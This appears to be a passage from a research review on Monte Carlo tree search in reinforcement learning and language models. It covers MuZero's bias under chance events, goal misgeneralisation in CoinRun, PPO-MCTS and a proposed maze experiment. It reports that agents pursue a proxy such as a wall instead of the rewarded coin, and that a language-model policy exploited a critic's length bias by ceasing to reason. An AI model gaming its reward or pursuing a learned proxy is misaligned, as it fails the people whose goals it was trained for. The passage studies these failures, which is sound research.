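Search also helps less when the prior has already learned from its results. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that trained MuZero agents played Atari well using the prior alone, and suggest that training had already given the prior most of the benefit of search. Go has too many positions for that, so search can still improve on the prior in each new position. The agents that He and colleagues trained on Cart Pole had layers of only 16 units. Such a small network may not be able to store everything learned from search, although they didn't test larger ones.

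Some of the measured gain may come from how the agents sampled their actions rather than from planning. In both studies, the agents without search sampled from the prior. In most of the tasks, the agents with search used a temperature below 1 by the end of training, which made them less likely to pick an inferior action by chance. However, He and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 in Breakout and search still helped there, so the difference in sampling can't explain the whole gain.

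In the Breakout agents, search beat the prior when the value head evaluated the leaves, but not when random rollouts did. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the value head's estimates, and the model seems to do little more than let the search apply them a few steps ahead.

A better model doesn't necessarily bring large gains. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search in the real simulator, between 25 and 625 simulations raised the median score by only about two points. The exception was Ms Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator gave the agent information that isn't shown on the screen, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

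### Mazes the agent has never seen

Planning should be most useful in new situations, where the prior has no stored answer. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then moving them to new ones, some from the same random generator and others with a different, hand-made layout.

Search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and scores fell sharply beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes. Scores with the simulator also began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

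That last decline points to the value head and the prior, which had learned from the wrong mazes. It can't come from the model, because the simulator made no errors. Tamassia and Böhmer later found a similar limit when they changed their mazes after training, and overcame it by stopping the search from returning to squares it had already visited. In MuZero, such a check would have to recognise repeated positions from predicted internal states, which can differ even when the positions are the same.

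### Environments with chance events

Randomness in the environment adds an error that more training data can't remove. *λ-models* (2023) showed that MuZero's training is sound in deterministic environments but doesn't generally recover the correct values when the next state is partly random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) showed that the problem remains even if the real environment replaces the learned model.

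Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, and the model samples one of the two with the correct probabilities. Training compares the value of the sampled state with the result that actually followed. Because the sample and the real outcome are independent, they differ half the time.

| Value of good state | Value of bad state | Average squared error |
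|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss is lower for the wrong values, so minimizing it pushes the value head towards giving both states the same value, even though the agent needs to tell them apart. MuZero's loss also includes a term for the value of the real current state, which pulls the estimates back towards 1 and 0. If both terms had equal weight in this example, the values would settle at 0.75 and 0.25.

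The original MuZero can't represent two possible outcomes of the same action separately, because its model predicts a single next state for each action. *λ-models* adds that the loss may still work well in some random environments. The bias doesn't arise from the rules of chess, shogi or Go, which involve no chance, but it could matter in a game like Minipacman, where the ghosts move partly at random.

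Researchers are still working out what such a model should be trained to predict. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style training mathematically in a simple class of control problems with linear dynamics and random noise. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides the internal state into slots for separate objects and adds a loss for predicting the next state.

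Hamrick and colleagues had tried a related change, training MuZero to predict future observations as well. The model became somewhat more accurate, but scores hardly changed in most tasks. In Acrobot, however, the agent that used search only for training targets began to earn rewards, after earning almost none without the extra training signal.

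## Whether search leaves less room for divergence than actor-critic training without it

A well-documented example of an agent acting against its own value estimate involves no search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on simple video games and then moved the goal. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than its training reward.

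### The coin and the wall

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The rewards were therefore consistent with at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right.

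After training, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The actor and critic were two outputs of one network, like the policy and value heads in AlphaZero. To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though they don't rule out some influence from the coin.

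The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

The critic makes a value error when it gives a high rating to a wall with no coin beside it. The actor shows value-goal divergence when it walks through that wall towards states that the critic rates lower. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the actor was never trained on whether to stop at the wall or go on, and the critic was never trained on what lay beyond it. Both outputs were therefore extrapolations, and they differed. The critic's lower ratings didn't stop the actor because the actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions.

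### Adding search to the same two heads

Suppose someone added AlphaZero's search to this trained agent, using the actor's probabilities as the policy prior and the critic as the value head. We know of no one who has tried this, so we worked out the three cases below from how the search works, using invented numbers. The coin is worth 1 instead of 10, and the critic's values are on the same scale. The discount factor is 0.999, as in the original training, and the exploration constant is 1.25.

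Search helps most when it uses the real game as its simulator and the coin is close enough for simulations to reach. A coin ten steps away returns about 0.99. If the critic assigns a value of 0.95 to the wall, 30 steps away, a simulation that ends there returns about 0.92, so the search favours the coin and the agent collects it. The critic's value for the wall is still too high, but this error no longer determines the move. Value-goal divergence measured against the raw critic increases, because the agent no longer follows the route with the highest critic value.

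This success depends on small differences. In training, an agent next to the wall was always about to get the coin, so the critic's estimate there should be close to 1. If it is 1.05, going to the wall returns 1.02, more than the coin does. A simulation in which the agent keeps pushing against the wall finds no reward, but its value falls by only 0.1% per step, compared with 5% in Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes. Simulations along that route must run at least 58 steps deep to return less than the coin.

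The actor can also keep the search away from the coin by giving the first step towards it a low probability. If that probability is 1% and the search value for going right is 0.92, AlphaZero's search first tries the step towards the coin after about 5,600 simulations.

If the coin is too far away for any simulation to reach, the critic scores every leaf. Its values are about the same with or without a coin, so nothing directs the search to the coin and the agent heads for the wall. Search could still change what the agent does at the wall. The critic's estimates are lower beyond a permeable wall, so with enough simulations the agent would stop in front of it. If the actor gives moving right a probability of 99% and stopping has a search value 0.1 higher than moving right, stopping becomes the most-visited move after about 600 simulations, so an agent limited to 50 would still walk through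 the wall.

If the agent stopped at the wall, its behaviour would match its critic's value estimates, which would remove the value-goal divergence that Langosco and colleagues observed. But the agent would earn no more reward than before, because the error in those estimates would remain and would now control its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that the critic had learned to value the coin and only the actor had gone wrong. The outcome would then be better, because search could lead the agent towards a distant coin.

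The least favourable case is when the agent searches with a learned model instead of the real game, as in MuZero. The reward predictor learns from levels where the agent reaches the coin and the wall at almost the same moment, so it may associate the reward with the wall. Simulations then predict a reward of 1 for reaching the wall and little for reaching the coin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of this kind of failure, in which a learned model can make search confidently wrong. The prior, the value head and the predicted reward can all favour the wall, so the agent goes there. There is then no head disagreement or value-goal divergence to reveal the fault, and a larger search budget doesn't help. Only further training could correct the predictor, after the agent had reached the wall and received no reward.

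Searching during training wouldn't necessarily prevent divergence. The coin is beside the wall in every training level, even in a perfect simulator, so a longer search provides no evidence about whether the reward comes from the coin or the wall.

### PPO-MCTS: a language model that keeps its critic

When search can't reach the reward, it can help only if the critic has information that the actor doesn't use. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't throw away your value model!* with language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The policy gives a probability for each possible next token. During PPO training, a separate value model learns to estimate the return from unfinished text, and engineers usually discard it afterwards. Their method, PPO-MCTS, keeps the value model and runs MCTS for every token, with the policy as the prior and the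 value model scoring the leaves.

They changed the placeholder for unvisited tokens from zero to the value of the text so far. Some values were in the tens, so with a placeholder of zero the search hardly explored beyond the policy's first choice.

In the main test, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive way, or the reverse, in at most 20 tokens. The search ran 50 simulations per token. A sentiment classifier had supplied the reward in training, but the search had no access to it, so the value model scored even the finished texts. This setup matches the CoinRun case where the coin is out of reach.

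The table gives the results for positive continuations. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, and a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50 texts, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of 50 texts, chosen by the classifier | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model, one token ahead | 62.5% | 4.94 |
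| MCTS with the classifier | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| MCTS with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| Policy alone, trained 10 times as long | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| Same longer training, with MCTS | 96.2% | 3.82 |

MCTS raised the success rate by 34 points without changing any weights. For negative continuations, the rate rose from 65.3% to 91.1%. The value model therefore seems to have contained information that the policy wasn't using, but several comparisons suggest that this accounts for only part of the gain.

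With one simulation and one candidate token, the method always takes the policy's most likely token, and 64.1% of the texts were positive. About 12 of the 34 points may therefore come from no longer sampling at random. Search also did well even with the classifier, which wasn't trained on unfinished text, so looking ahead helps with either evaluator. In searches of ten simulations, flattening the prior's probabilities raised the success rate from 62.6% to 79.0%, probably because the search could then try more of the less likely tokens.

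Longer training brought the policy alone to almost the same success rate as search had reached, though it became somewhat less fluent. The policy could therefore learn part of what search added. But MCTS still improved the longer-trained policy by another ten points.

The value model was much less useful without a tree search. Using it to choose among 50 finished texts didn't help. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't train the value model to match the reward of a finished text. In a chatbot task, choosing each token by its value one step ahead cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, while MCTS raised it slightly, to 1.75. Hamrick and colleagues also found, in tests with Sokoban, that following the value estimate one step ahead did worse than following the policy.

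Human judges agreed that MCTS produced more of the desired sentiment, preferring its positive texts by 49% to 27%. However, they found the policy's own texts more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive continuations and 50% to 30% for negative ones. Liu and colleagues say that their method maintained relevance, but these ratings suggest that it improved sentiment partly by sacrificing relevance, which was not rewarded.

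The experiment shows that search can extract useful information from a critic, but the CoinRun critic had little information about the coin. The experiment doesn't test goal misgeneralisation, because the goal didn't change after training.

### Value-guided decoding since 2025

Many recent language models have no critic to reuse. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of reasoning models have largely dropped the critic because it is expensive and they consider its estimates unreliable. One exception is *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for long computer tasks using an actor and a separate critic with 122 billion parameters each.

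Researchers can also train a value model separately. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions to maths problems. Their search writes solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens, samples two continuations of each partial solution, and keeps those with the highest values. It then chooses the answer by a vote weighted by value.

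With a solver of the same size and a budget of 256 solutions per problem, the search averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems, and a majority vote averaged 39.7%. Weighting the votes by value, without any search, gave 43.2%. More than half of the gain therefore came from scoring finished solutions, which the value model in PPO-MCTS did badly.

With a 14-billion-parameter solver and a budget of 64, the advantage shrank to 61.0% against 59.6%, and on one of the four sets the search scored 59.6%, below the majority vote's 67.0%. This may be because the value model was trained on solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had completed. It predicts whether that smaller model would succeed from a given point, which may be a poor guide for a stronger one.

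A search over blocks also depends heavily on the policy's proposals. *MAVIS* (2025) notes that a search over whole reasoning steps can cover only a tiny sample of the possible steps. In recommendation systems, *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) uses value estimates to counter the policy's bias towards options that already have a high probability under it.

Other methods adjust the choice of each token directly. *Merge and Guide* (2025) multiplies the policy's probability for a token by an exponential of its value, much like the training target in Gumbel MuZero. The value can also measure something other than correctness, such as the probability that the finished text will be safe in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026).

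Li and colleagues' measurements suggest a limit for all these methods. During PPO training, their critic learned to predict whether a maths answer would be correct. After the first 256 tokens, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, but mostly because it could tell which problems were hard. For two attempts at the same problem, it did little better than chance after 256 tokens and reached 84% after 4,096. A search compares continuations of the same text, so it would get little help from this critic early in an answer.

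Li and colleagues also used the critic, with its weights fixed, as the only reward for further training. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower scores. A policy trained on the raw scores exploited this bias and stopped reasoning. When they corrected for length and reduced the score to pass or fail, the policy matched ordinary PPO without additional checked answers. The same bias could mislead a search that relied on the critic's raw scores.

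The policy network may already contain some of the critic's knowledge. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from the actor's internal states with a small added component. Training with this estimate did better on average than PPO with a separate critic on two language models. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is working. Pushing the activity towards higher value made the model justify its answers less. A policy network can therefore represent something like value without a value head, though neither result shows how fully the network's choices reflect that information.

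### An experiment on AlphaZero and MuZero

We searched preprints and found no goal-misgeneralisation experiment on AlphaZero or MuZero, but this search would miss work published only on forums or company websites. The nearest studies test whether an agent's skill carries over to new levels. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) did this with MuZero, and Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on unseen mazes. Neither study separated the source of reward from a cue that had always accompanied it.

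A small maze would be enough for such an experiment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built one where a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese. The cheese was usually in the top left corner during training and elsewhere in the tests. With ordinary PPO training, agents kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When training concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best return, about 1% was enough.

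The maze would suit a study of search because a program can copy its state exactly and calculate the best obtainable return. Researchers could therefore measure value error directly. They would compare four agents:

- a PPO agent that acts from its actor alone
- the same PPO agent with MCTS added after training, using the real maze and the real reward
- an AlphaZero-style agent, adapted to one player, that also uses the real maze to search during training
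- a MuZero agent with a learned model and reward predictor

The networks should be as similar as possible, and all the agents should train on the same levels for the same number of steps. The agents should also reach the cheese about equally often in training, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for a difference in goals. One set of agents would train with the cheese always in the corner, and others with it elsewhere in 1% or 10% of levels. The researchers would then freeze the weights and move the cheese to between 2 and 30 steps from the start, away from the route to the corner.

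*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives criteria for interpreting the results. The agent must behave well in training and then, without further training, behave badly in the new setting while scoring close to the optimum on some other non-trivial task there. In this maze, the other task would be reaching the corner. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and the same baseline would work for the cheese.

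Before running any search, the researchers would test each part of the network separately. They would record which route the prior gives the higher probability at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. They would compare the value head's estimates for the same square with the cheese present, absent and moved. For MuZero, they would also check the predicted reward for stepping onto cheese away from the corner and for stepping into an empty corner. This would show whether the reward predictor had learned the wrong goal or only the value head had.

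Each agent with search would then run with 0, 10, 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 simulations per move. The researchers would record how many simulations reached the cheese and how often the agent chose a square that its value head rated below another it could reach. Also limiting the tree's depth, as Hamrick and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of looking further ahead from that of a larger search.

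Two further changes would help locate the fault. Giving MuZero's search the real rewards, and then the real maze too, would separate errors in the reward predictor from errors in the rest of the model. Blocking loops in the search, as Tamassia and Böhmer did, would show whether a better search alone could get an agent out of the corner.

If the reasoning about CoinRun is right, the agents that search the real maze should switch from the corner to the cheese as their simulation budgets grow, and they should need more simulations when the cheese is further away. A MuZero agent whose reward predictor gives the corner a higher reward than the cheese shouldn't switch at any budget until its search receives the real rewards. The AlphaZero-style agent might instead head for cheese that none of its simulations reach, even though it had trained only with the cheese in the corner. That would mean its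 value head had learned to value the cheese itself, an effect of training with search that this reasoning doesn't predict.
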